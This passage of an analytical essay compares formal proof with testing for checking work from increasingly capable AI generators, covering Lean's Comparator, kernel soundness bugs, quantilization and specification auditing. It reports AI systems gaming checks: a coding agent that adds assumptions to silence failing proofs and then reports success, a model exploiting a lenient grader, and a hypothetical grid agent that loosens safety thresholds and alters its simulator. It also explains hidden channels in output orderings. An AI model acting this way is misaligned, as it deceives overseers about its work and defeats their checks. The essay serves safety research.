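Comparator is a program for checking Lean proofs from people or systems that may be trying to cheat. The user writes a trusted file, called the challenge, that contains the theorem without a proof. The stranger supplies a solution. As Reservoir's *Comparator* describes, the program then works through these steps:

1. It builds both files in a sandbox, because a Lean file can run arbitrary code while it is being compiled.
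2. It exports the results to a simpler format, again in a sandbox.
3. It confirms that the theorem, and every definition the theorem uses, is the same in both files.
4. It confirms that the proof uses only permitted axioms, normally Lean's three standard ones.
5. It runs the whole solution through the kernel again, and through a second kernel if the user has asked for one.

The export step is there because Lean normally loads compiled files straight into memory, so a malformed file could corrupt the checker before it checks anything.

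These steps stop most of the tricks described so far. The short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem fails at step 4 because of its extra axiom. Step 5 also seems to stop DeepSeek's proofs, because it can't replay a theorem that Lean never produced, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues count the fault behind them among the problems that Comparator doesn't solve. Hulin's bug didn't affect Comparator. Kumar's did, because the hidden argument survived the export and the official kernel still failed to check it. Two of the five definite soundness problems listed for version 4.33.0 could get past Comparator when it used only that kernel.

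The user still has to trust the challenge file, the sandbox, Comparator's code, at least one of the kernels, the operating system and the hardware. The sandbox has a known vulnerability, which the developers expect Linux 7.1 to fix, and Comparator's instructions include a command to guard against it. The user must also not have compiled the stranger's file beforehand, because compiling it could have let it alter the challenge.

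In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) used Comparator to test five AI systems on 68 open problems, with a budget of $300 for each problem. Each system worked in an isolated container without network access, and only the text of its solution went to a separate container for checking, so a system could alter its own copy of Lean without affecting the verdict. GPT-6 Astra solved 3 per cent of the problems and the others solved none.

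Those low scores are some evidence that the checking works. Evidently no system got a proof of False past Comparator, since that would have let it "solve" every problem. The evidence is limited because the systems were asked to solve the problems honestly and may never have tried to attack the checker.

SafeVerify is a simpler program with a similar purpose. Reservoir's *SafeVerify* describes how the program compares two compiled files, one with the intended theorems and one with the submission, runs both through the kernel, and checks the names, statements and axioms. People have used it on solutions from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and other provers, and on some entries for PutnamBench's leaderboard. It doesn't protect the computer while the submission compiles, so Reservoir recommends compiling it in a sandbox. SafeVerify also reads the compiled files directly, which Comparator avoids.

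### What a second kernel adds

An independent kernel implements the same logic in different code, so a false proof has to get past both. Nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in the language Rust, is the main one for Lean. Another, lean4lean, copies its treatment of data types from the official kernel. The faults of summer 2026 affected them differently:

| Fault in the official kernel or its runtime | Nanoda | Lean4lean |
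|---|---|---|
| Unchecked arguments in data types (Kumar) | Lacked this fault, but Kumar's proof exploited another one | Affected |
| Equality depended on earlier questions | Caught both exploits | Not reported |
| Wrong answer about what is a proposition | Accepted the false proof | Believed unaffected |
| Overflowing counter in the runtime | Unaffected | Not reported |

Nanoda caught some faults and missed others, so a second kernel helps but can't guarantee that one of the two is right. Kumar's proof is the more worrying case because the official kernel never inspected its hidden argument, and the older version of nanoda inspected it but wrongly accepted it. Nanoda's developers had fixed that fault a week before Gopinathan's report, so the current version would have rejected the proof. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but he couldn't rule out that the model had seen the report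 about nanoda.

Many program verifiers have no small kernel. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, points out that Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, turns a program and its specification into logical queries for a solver called z3. If z3 reports that no counterexample exists, Verus accepts the program. The user must therefore trust both the translation and z3, a large program with dozens of known soundness bugs. Philipp also cites a coding agent that silenced failing parts of a proof by adding an assumption and then reported success.

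Certificates remove much of this need for trust. Suppose a solver claims that no choice of true and false for x and y can satisfy four conditions:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

Suppose a solver reports that a set of conditions can't all be met. Its certificate can show that x must be true, because if x were false, condition 1 would require y to be true and condition 2 would require y to be false. But if x is true, conditions 3 and 4 conflict over y in the same way, so the solver's report is correct. A checker only has to verify these steps, so it can be much smaller than the solver that found them.

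Philipp had AI agents write two separate checkers for most kinds of certificate and prove them correct with different tools. The checkers confirmed all 3,726 solver queries from the verification of 20 Rust packages. The project also found soundness defects in five solvers, including z3, and in three existing proof checkers. When Philipp planted defects to test the system, the verified checkers stopped every attack, but the tools that enforced the agents' working rules failed in six places. So the weak points were mostly in the surrounding tools, as with Lean's front end. Philipp still has to trust, among other things, the kernel of the proof system Isabelle and several translators and file readers.

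### Why a theory can't vouch for itself

A perfect kernel would still be useless if its logic were inconsistent, meaning that the logic allowed a genuine proof of False. In 1931, Kurt Gödel showed in his second incompleteness theorem that no consistent theory can prove its own consistency if it covers basic arithmetic and a computer can list its axioms.

Gödel built a sentence G that is true exactly when the theory has no proof of G. If the theory proved G, it could also prove that this proof exists, and so prove that G is false. A consistent theory therefore can't prove G. The theory can formalize this argument, and so prove "if the theory is consistent, then G". If it could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which a consistent theory can't do.

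Such a proof wouldn't be very reassuring anyway, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. Mathematicians can instead prove one theory consistent by assuming that another is. Mario Carneiro did this for Lean's logic in 2019, assuming that ordinary set theory remains consistent when one adds axioms for certain very large sets.

Consistency is also enough to guarantee that every safety claim the logic proves about the formal model is true. Suppose the logic proved that no run of a program breaks the specification, but some run did. Tracing that run step by step would give a proof, in the same logic, that it breaks the specification, so the logic would be inconsistent.

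An inconsistency in Lean's logic would probably also undermine set theory, which mathematicians have used heavily for about a century without finding an inconsistency. The faults in Lean's checker have been ordinary programming errors, such as a missing check and an overflowing counter. De Moura described Kumar's bug as an implementation bug rather than a hole in the theory. An optimizer looking for a proof of False would therefore do better to search for bugs in the checker's code than for a flaw in the logic.

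### One target for everyone

Advocates of proof can accept all of this and still argue that a proof checker is easier to defend than tests because, as Kang and Kim point out, many proofs share it. One repair to the checker then protects every later proof.

Much of the record supports them. Researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere attacked the same kernel, and all its users can benefit from the repairs. The developers also kept one of OpenAI's exploits as a permanent test. By contrast, Adamczewski and Bloom describe a benchmark of 50 open problems, each with a separately written checking program. In July 2026 its maintainers removed two of the problems because their checkers could not reliably recognize correct solutions. These failures show how hard it is to write a new checker for each problem, but they don't show how easily an optimizer could fool one.

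Users can also run old proofs through a repaired checker. A fault in Rocq could undermine Claude's proofs for all 239 fuzz-test entry points, but a single repair would let Anthropic check them all again without writing new proofs. Any invalid proof that depended on the fault should then fail. Rechecking comes too late if somebody has already acted on an invalid proof, for instance by giving a dangerous program access to a network.

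Sharing a checker also raises the reward for breaking it, because a proof of False works for every theorem the checker handles, while a trick that passes one project's tests is usually useless elsewhere. Someone who found such a proof might keep it secret. Fixes protect only people who install them, and many projects stay on old versions to keep their files working. SafeVerify has separate branches for checking published solutions in Lean 4.9.0, 4.14.0 and 4.15.0, all of which predate the fix for the bug that DeepSeek's prover exploited.

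On balance, the defenders' claim seems right for users who run Comparator with two up-to-date kernels. These users still rely on other people finding faults before an attacker uses them, and fast repairs are little evidence that this will happen. The developers took only an hour to repair Kumar's bug once they knew of it, but by then his disproof had been public for three days.

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* announces a wager about this kind of delay. The bet is on whether, within a year, someone will publish a flawed AI-generated proof that passes Comparator, that at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss, and whose flaw takes at least 48 hours to come to light. The flaw could be a bug in Lean or a subtle mistake in the theorem's statement. A second kernel would not catch a mistake in the statement.

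## How the comparison changes as the generator grows more capable

Any check may accept some unsafe candidates, and a more capable generator is better at finding them. Whether growing capability favours proof or testing depends on which unsafe candidates each method accepts and how hard they are to find.

### Which set contains the other

Suppose the tests and the proof use the same specification and the same world model, and the proof checker is sound. A proof covers every input, including the test inputs, so every proved program would also pass the tests. Testing therefore accepts every unsafe program that proof accepts, and possibly others.

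Accepting fewer programs doesn't guarantee that a typical accepted program is safer. Suppose 1,000 programs pass the tests, 10 of them unsafe, and only 20 of the 1,000 have accepted proofs because the rest are too hard to prove. If 5 of those 20 are unsafe, requiring proof halves the number of unsafe programs accepted but raises their share from 1 to 25 per cent. This can happen when bad programs are the easiest to prove, as some were in Tan's Dafny experiment. A program picked at random from those accepted would then be more likely to be safe under testing, although an attacker looking for an unsafe one would have fewer to find under proof.

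If the tests run on the real system, each check rejects some candidates that the other accepts. A program with a keyed backdoor will almost certainly pass the tests but has no valid proof. A reactor plan that depends on a reaction missing from the model may have a valid proof but overheat at its first trial. Engineers who require both checks reject both candidates.

Known answers can add independent information even when a verifier checks everything. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), language models wrote contracts for 110 Dafny programs. Some programs passed the verifier but failed assertions with known answers, because their contracts guaranteed too little. The researchers also used negative tests, which are claims that should fail, and sent the error back to the model whenever the verifier accepted one. With this feedback,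 Claude Opus 4.5 repaired all four programs whose contracts had certain other faults.

A capable generator can aim for flawed candidates that pass both proof and testing. It could write a program that triggers a fault in the unverified runtime, but only on a secret input. Both checks would miss the fault, since the proof assumes that the runtime works and ordinary tests would never use that input. Requiring both makes the generator's task harder but not impossible.

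### An invented search

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in 1,000 candidates that pass the tests is unsafe, compared with one in 10 million candidates with accepted proofs. Suppose also that the generator searches for an unsafe candidate by drawing accepted candidates independently, and that it can identify an unsafe one when it draws it. If a share f of accepted candidates is unsafe, the probability that it finds one within N draws is 1 − (1 − f)^N.

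| Accepted candidates drawn | Chance of finding an unsafe one that passed the tests | Chance of finding an unsafe one with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | Nearly 100% | 9.5% |
| 1 billion | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

As optimization pressure increases, proof's lead over testing grows from 63 percentage points to almost 100, falls to about 90, and then disappears. Both sides of the dispute can therefore be right about different amounts of pressure. The generator always needs about 10,000 times as many draws to beat proof as to beat the tests. If the number of draws it could make grew tenfold each year, it would beat proof four years after it beat the tests.

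Proof delays the point at which a more capable generator finds an unsafe candidate that passes the check, and the delay is permanent if no such candidate exists. This requires every part of the trusted base to be correct, with a uniform error bound if the world model is inexact. It may be enough for such candidates to exist but be out of the generator's reach. If they made up one in 10^30 of the candidates it draws, a billion draws would have almost no chance of finding one.

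Nobody can measure a share this small by sampling. By the 3/n rule, engineers would need about 30 million accepted candidates, all independently confirmed safe, to show that fewer than one in 10 million is unsafe. In practice, they have to argue from the trusted base that the set of unsafe accepted candidates is empty or very hard to reach.

Real searches rarely make independent draws. A model may produce a million variations on a few ideas, so its chance of success could be well below the one in the table. A search guided by an understanding of a fault can do much better, even when very few outputs would exploit it. The people who found the faults in Lean's kernel did not draw proofs at random, and anyone who knew about one of those faults could have built an exploit deliberately.

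In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model can produce answers that a check misjudges. They trained a small language model to explain the decisions of access-control rules by naming the features of a request that settled the outcome. Only 124,416 requests were possible, so a program could work out the right features exactly. One flawed check tested only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision. Naming extra features could raise the score on this check but never lower it, and one explanation from late in training named eight features when three were enough. The model's score on the flawed check ended at 0.94, while its true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training with the exact check raised the true score to 0.87.

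Flawed checks did no harm if they still ranked good explanations above bad ones. The researchers conclude that training leads a model to exploit a check that gives too much credit for something the model can already do. Such a check lowered the true score in all ten repeat runs, but the size of the drop varied, and the models had only about 4 billion parameters.

The table also assumes that the generator selects for unsafe candidates. A generator that doesn't, and stops at its first accepted candidate, returns an unsafe one with probability f however many rejections came before, so proof's lead doesn't shrink with more attempts. If the generator instead looks for the fastest accepted program, the result depends on whether unsafe programs tend to be faster. They were faster when compilers deleted null-pointer checks. If unsafe programs tend to be slower, more search makes the outcome safer.

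The table includes only accepted candidates. If a generator needs a hundred attempts for each accepted proof but passes the tests every time, requiring proof slows it by another factor of 100. This extra protection shrinks as the generator gets better at writing proofs.

A good record with weaker generators may also provide little evidence about stronger ones. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says that the ways a proxy can fail tend to appear one after another as optimization increases. Selection of random errors comes early and deliberate gaming comes last, partly because an adversary has reason to wait until testing is over.

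### Reviewers that grow stronger too

Defenders can also use more capable AI. *SWE-Proof* (2026), a study of whether language models can fix real software issues with machine-checked proofs, has AI auditors attack each specification before use. One auditor tries to write a wrong program that meets the specification. Another looks for a case where the specification conflicts with the issue report, and a third looks for a gap between the verified model and the patch that will run.

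The study's own specifications almost never failed in about 3,000 searches for wrong programs and about as many for disagreements. The same procedure rejected between a third and a half of model-written specifications in one setting and close to two thirds when the models did the whole job themselves. *SWE-Proof* cautions that a clean result means only that a particular attacker failed within a particular budget.

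The auditors have the advantage of searching first. If they are as capable as the generator and search for as long, they will probably find most of the gaps it could find. But a company may use its strongest model as the generator, so its auditors may be no more capable than that model.

Better provers can also make a failed proof more informative. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) gives an example of a faulty specification for finding the first of the longest strings in a list. If the list contains "a" twice, the specification requires 1 to be at most 0, so no prover can verify a program that returns the right answer. An engineer might reasonably assume that a weak prover had stopped too soon, but the same failure from a strong prover would be a good reason to inspect the specification. When a specification requires too little, however, a stronger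 prover only finds the proof sooner.

A fault report should also identify which part of the contract to repair. *Spec-Harness* (2026) discusses a contract for a function that swaps upper-case and lower-case letters. The contract allows too few inputs and guarantees too little about the output. One widely used measure scores it 0.36, but the score doesn't show that the input condition needs loosening and the output guarantee needs strengthening. An empty contract scores 0.09, only because the verifier fails to prove a range check in one altered program.

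Training an AI reviewer is also difficult because tests can't confirm that a program is correct. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) gave a model a reward of b for answering "correct" and r for a counterexample that worked. If its counterexamples work with probability p, an honest attempt on a faulty program gets an average reward of pr, while falsely answering "correct" always gets b. In their experiments, models trained with pr greater than b did not end up bluffing. For one coding model, p started at 0.735, so r had to be at least about 1.4 times b to meet this condition.

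If a better generator's faults were so hard to find that only one counterexample in five worked, the same rule would require r to be more than five times b. But setting r too high leads models to call correct programs faulty. When pr was three times b, both coding models in the experiment did this for about half of the correct programs.

### One model in every role

It is convenient to let one model write the program, specification and tests, and then review all three. The essay *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* describes asking an early version of Gemini to test a deliberately faulty insertion sort. Gemini wrote the test, but it also corrected the function, tested the corrected version and reported a pass. That result was accurate for the corrected function, but it did not help find the fault in the original.

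*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar problem with 1,403 C programs from programming contests, 903 of which were wrong. Each model received the problem description and a program, without being told whether the program was correct, and wrote a specification for a verifier to check the program against. A faithful specification should make a wrong program fail.

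Only about a quarter of the wrong programs received a usable specification classified as faithful. For GPT-5.5, 33 wrong programs passed the verifier. Six of their specifications were too weak to expose the fault, and the other 27 followed the faulty code instead of the description. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini produced 35 weak specifications and 48 that followed the code, so the stronger model reduced weak specifications much more than it reduced copying. These labels are approximate because Wang and colleagues assigned them by running tests, and they could not classify 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications.

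One of their examples shows why copying the program helps when the goal is a successful proof. In a contest problem, a pattern starts with one cell and gains all the neighbouring cells at each later stage. A correct program computes the number of cells at stage n as 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the program, it put the same formula in the specification, and the verifier accepted it immediately. When the model was also given the description, it followed the description more closely by defining the count step by step, with 4(n − 1) new cells at stage n. Both definitions give 1, 5 and 13 for the first three stages, but the verifier couldn't prove that they always agree.

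On correct programs, the models' specifications passed the verifier 22.7 per cent of the time when the models saw only the code, and 18.5 per cent when they also saw the description. A company that rewarded a model for successful proofs might therefore teach it to ignore the description.

Separating the steps inside one model didn't help much. Wang and colleagues asked each model to work out the intended behaviour from the description before seeing the code. Across three models, the number of faithful specifications for wrong programs rose only from 676 to 680, out of 2,709 attempts. Several rounds of repair raised the total to 799, but GPT-5.5's total fell slightly, from 256 to 251. A failed proof is a useful signal when the program is right, but when it is wrong, the easiest repair may be to make the specification wrong as well.

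If a model never notices a certain kind of fault, using more copies of it as reviewers won't help catch that fault, and neither will adding other models with the same blind spot. A generator built on the reviewer's model could also try its work on a private copy of that reviewer before submitting it.

Human review can break this dependence if people don't just accept the model's account of what it has proved. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, recommends having the verifier check the answer and a person check the question. One commenter on *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* writes the main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible, hoping that any mistakes will at least be random. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications, and an engineer could require a program to meet all of them.

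### Searching less hard

Another approach limits the search itself. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilization, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, for example one that weights each action by how likely a person is to take it. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and chooses at random from that fraction.

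Because the quantilizer keeps a fraction q of the original probability, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If every action has some cost that is never negative, even one nobody has thought to measure, it follows that

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution.

Choosing from the top 10 per cent therefore raises the expected cost at most tenfold, and choosing from the top 1 per cent at most a hundredfold.

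In the invented search, one in 10 million proved programs is unsafe. A quantilizer that ranks these programs by speed and picks at random from the fastest 1 per cent returns an unsafe one with probability at most one in 100,000. This limit holds even if the unsafe programs are the fastest of all, whereas the fastest of a billion random draws would then almost certainly be unsafe. Taking the fastest of 100 random draws gives the same limit, so a quantilizer is in effect a search of limited strength. It also misses any good program that only a stronger search would find.

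The guarantee depends on the base distribution. *When to use quantilization* argues that a teacher who writes a reward may forget some possible failures, but probably not the mistakes they often make themselves. This is a reason to trust a distribution based on what people do. The guarantee doesn't help if a malicious generator supplies the base distribution, because the bound is then a hundred times a cost that is already large. For a task that nobody can do, human actions may also contain almost nothing useful to choose from.

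*Embedded Agency* raises the further problem of how to estimate the expected cost and decide how much risk to accept. Risks also add up over repeated choices. If each choice has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure, a thousand independent choices have about a 1 per cent chance of at least one failure. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives a polynomial-time algorithm, but the guarantee still requires a limit on the hidden cost.

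In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a broader case for limiting optimization pressure. They imagine an AI agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds and then alters the simulator to keep passing the tests. An incompetent agent would struggle to get any change accepted.

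Their theorem gives conditions under which a very capable agent with a fixed objective about outcomes causes a catastrophe unless the objective contains a prohibitive amount of information about what people want. Identifying one safe outcome is not enough, because the agent may be unable to bring it about, so the objective must also identify alternatives. More alternatives are needed when each is less likely to be attainable. They also prove that some simple objective, combined with some limited amount of optimization pressure, does better than acting without any information.

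An engineer can't use that result to decide how much pressure to apply. The main theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, though a second version relaxes this assumption. The theorem's conclusions apply more naturally to a general-purpose agent than to a program that only has to avoid writing outside a buffer.

A tester can also reduce pressure by telling the generator less about the test results. Suppose 500 secret tests return only a single "pass" or "fail". If the generator stops at its first pass and makes at most 100 attempts, the earlier ceiling of (3 + ln N)/n limits the failure rate to about 1.5 per cent. If it keeps submitting programs after a pass, the 100 verdicts could lead it to any of 2^100 final programs, which raises the ceiling to about 14 per cent. If it sees a score out of 500 each time, there are 501^100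 possible sequences of scores, and the formula gives no useful limit. These are worst cases, but they show why coarse verdicts are safer than detailed ones.

Withholding information also makes honest work harder. STOKE needed counterexamples to find correct programs, and repair rounds helped the models in Wang and colleagues' study write provable specifications for correct code. One compromise is to give the generator full results from one set of checks and keep another set for a single final verdict. This works for tests but not for a public proof checker, which the generator can run any number of times.

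A narrow output format gives the generator fewer ways to cause harm. For example, instead of writing a sorting program, the generator could return only the order in which to place the entries. A small trusted program would then rearrange the list and check the result, so no code from the generator would run. The generator would still have some freedom if entries could tie, as when customer records are sorted by age. Ten customers of the same age can appear in about 3.6 million orders, enough to hide a 21-bit message. Requiring tied entries to stay in their original order removes this freedom.

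Three dials with ten settings each allow only 1,000 plans for the reactor. Engineers could check every plan against the model and perhaps examine the unusual ones by hand. A format this narrow wouldn't suit a generator that has to write an operating system.

### Four kinds of task

The two conditions that vary most between tasks are the completeness of the specification and the accuracy of the world model.

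| Task | How complete can the specification be? | How complete can the world model be? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a program within its own memory | Complete for that property | Good for the processor's rules, weaker for hardware faults |
| Keeping an AI system inside a sandbox | Good if engineers know every permitted route out | As good as their list of connected services and devices |
| Controlling a physical machine | Good for measurable limits, poor for broad aims | Good within known ranges, uncertain outside them |
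| Giving open-ended advice | Limited to particular bans | Poor, because it would have to include people's reactions |

Memory safety suits proof best. The same short specification works for many programs, so reviewers can study it closely, and more capable provers can extend the guarantee to more software. A capable attacker would have to target the layers beneath what the proof covers, such as the runtime or the memory chips. Engineers can extend the proof to more of these layers, but *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* points out that each one makes the theorem statement longer and gives people more to review.

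The purpose of a sandbox is clear, but its boundary is less certain. An engineer can prove that a monitor enforces the formal access rules, but leaving out one rule can still do a lot of damage. In Arunkumar and colleagues' access-control system, omitting one rule changed about 10 per cent of decisions, and only someone with the correct rules could have noticed. The system inside the sandbox can also keep looking for routes after the proof is finished. Capable attackers working for the defender should therefore test the real sandbox, and engineers should add every route the attackers find to the formal description.

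For a physical controller, the value of a proof depends largely on whether the designer might be hostile. When honest engineers design a controller to cope with weather and worn parts, a proof that assumes cautious ranges for those conditions can be very useful, even though its model is imperfect. But if a capable generator designs the controller to fail, it can use the same ranges to work out which conditions to avoid and which to seek out. As with the reactor, engineers would then need firm physical limits and trials on the real machine.

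Open-ended advice is the hardest case. Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and the underlying reality, with a gap between each and the next. People may disagree even about which properties they want in advice about a career or a war. A proof can cover some restrictions on the adviser, such as keeping it off the network or rejecting any drug dose above a maximum that pharmacists have approved, but it can't show that the advice is wise. Testers and expert readers have to judge that, and a very capable adviser under strong pressure to please them could learn to write advice that merely looks good.
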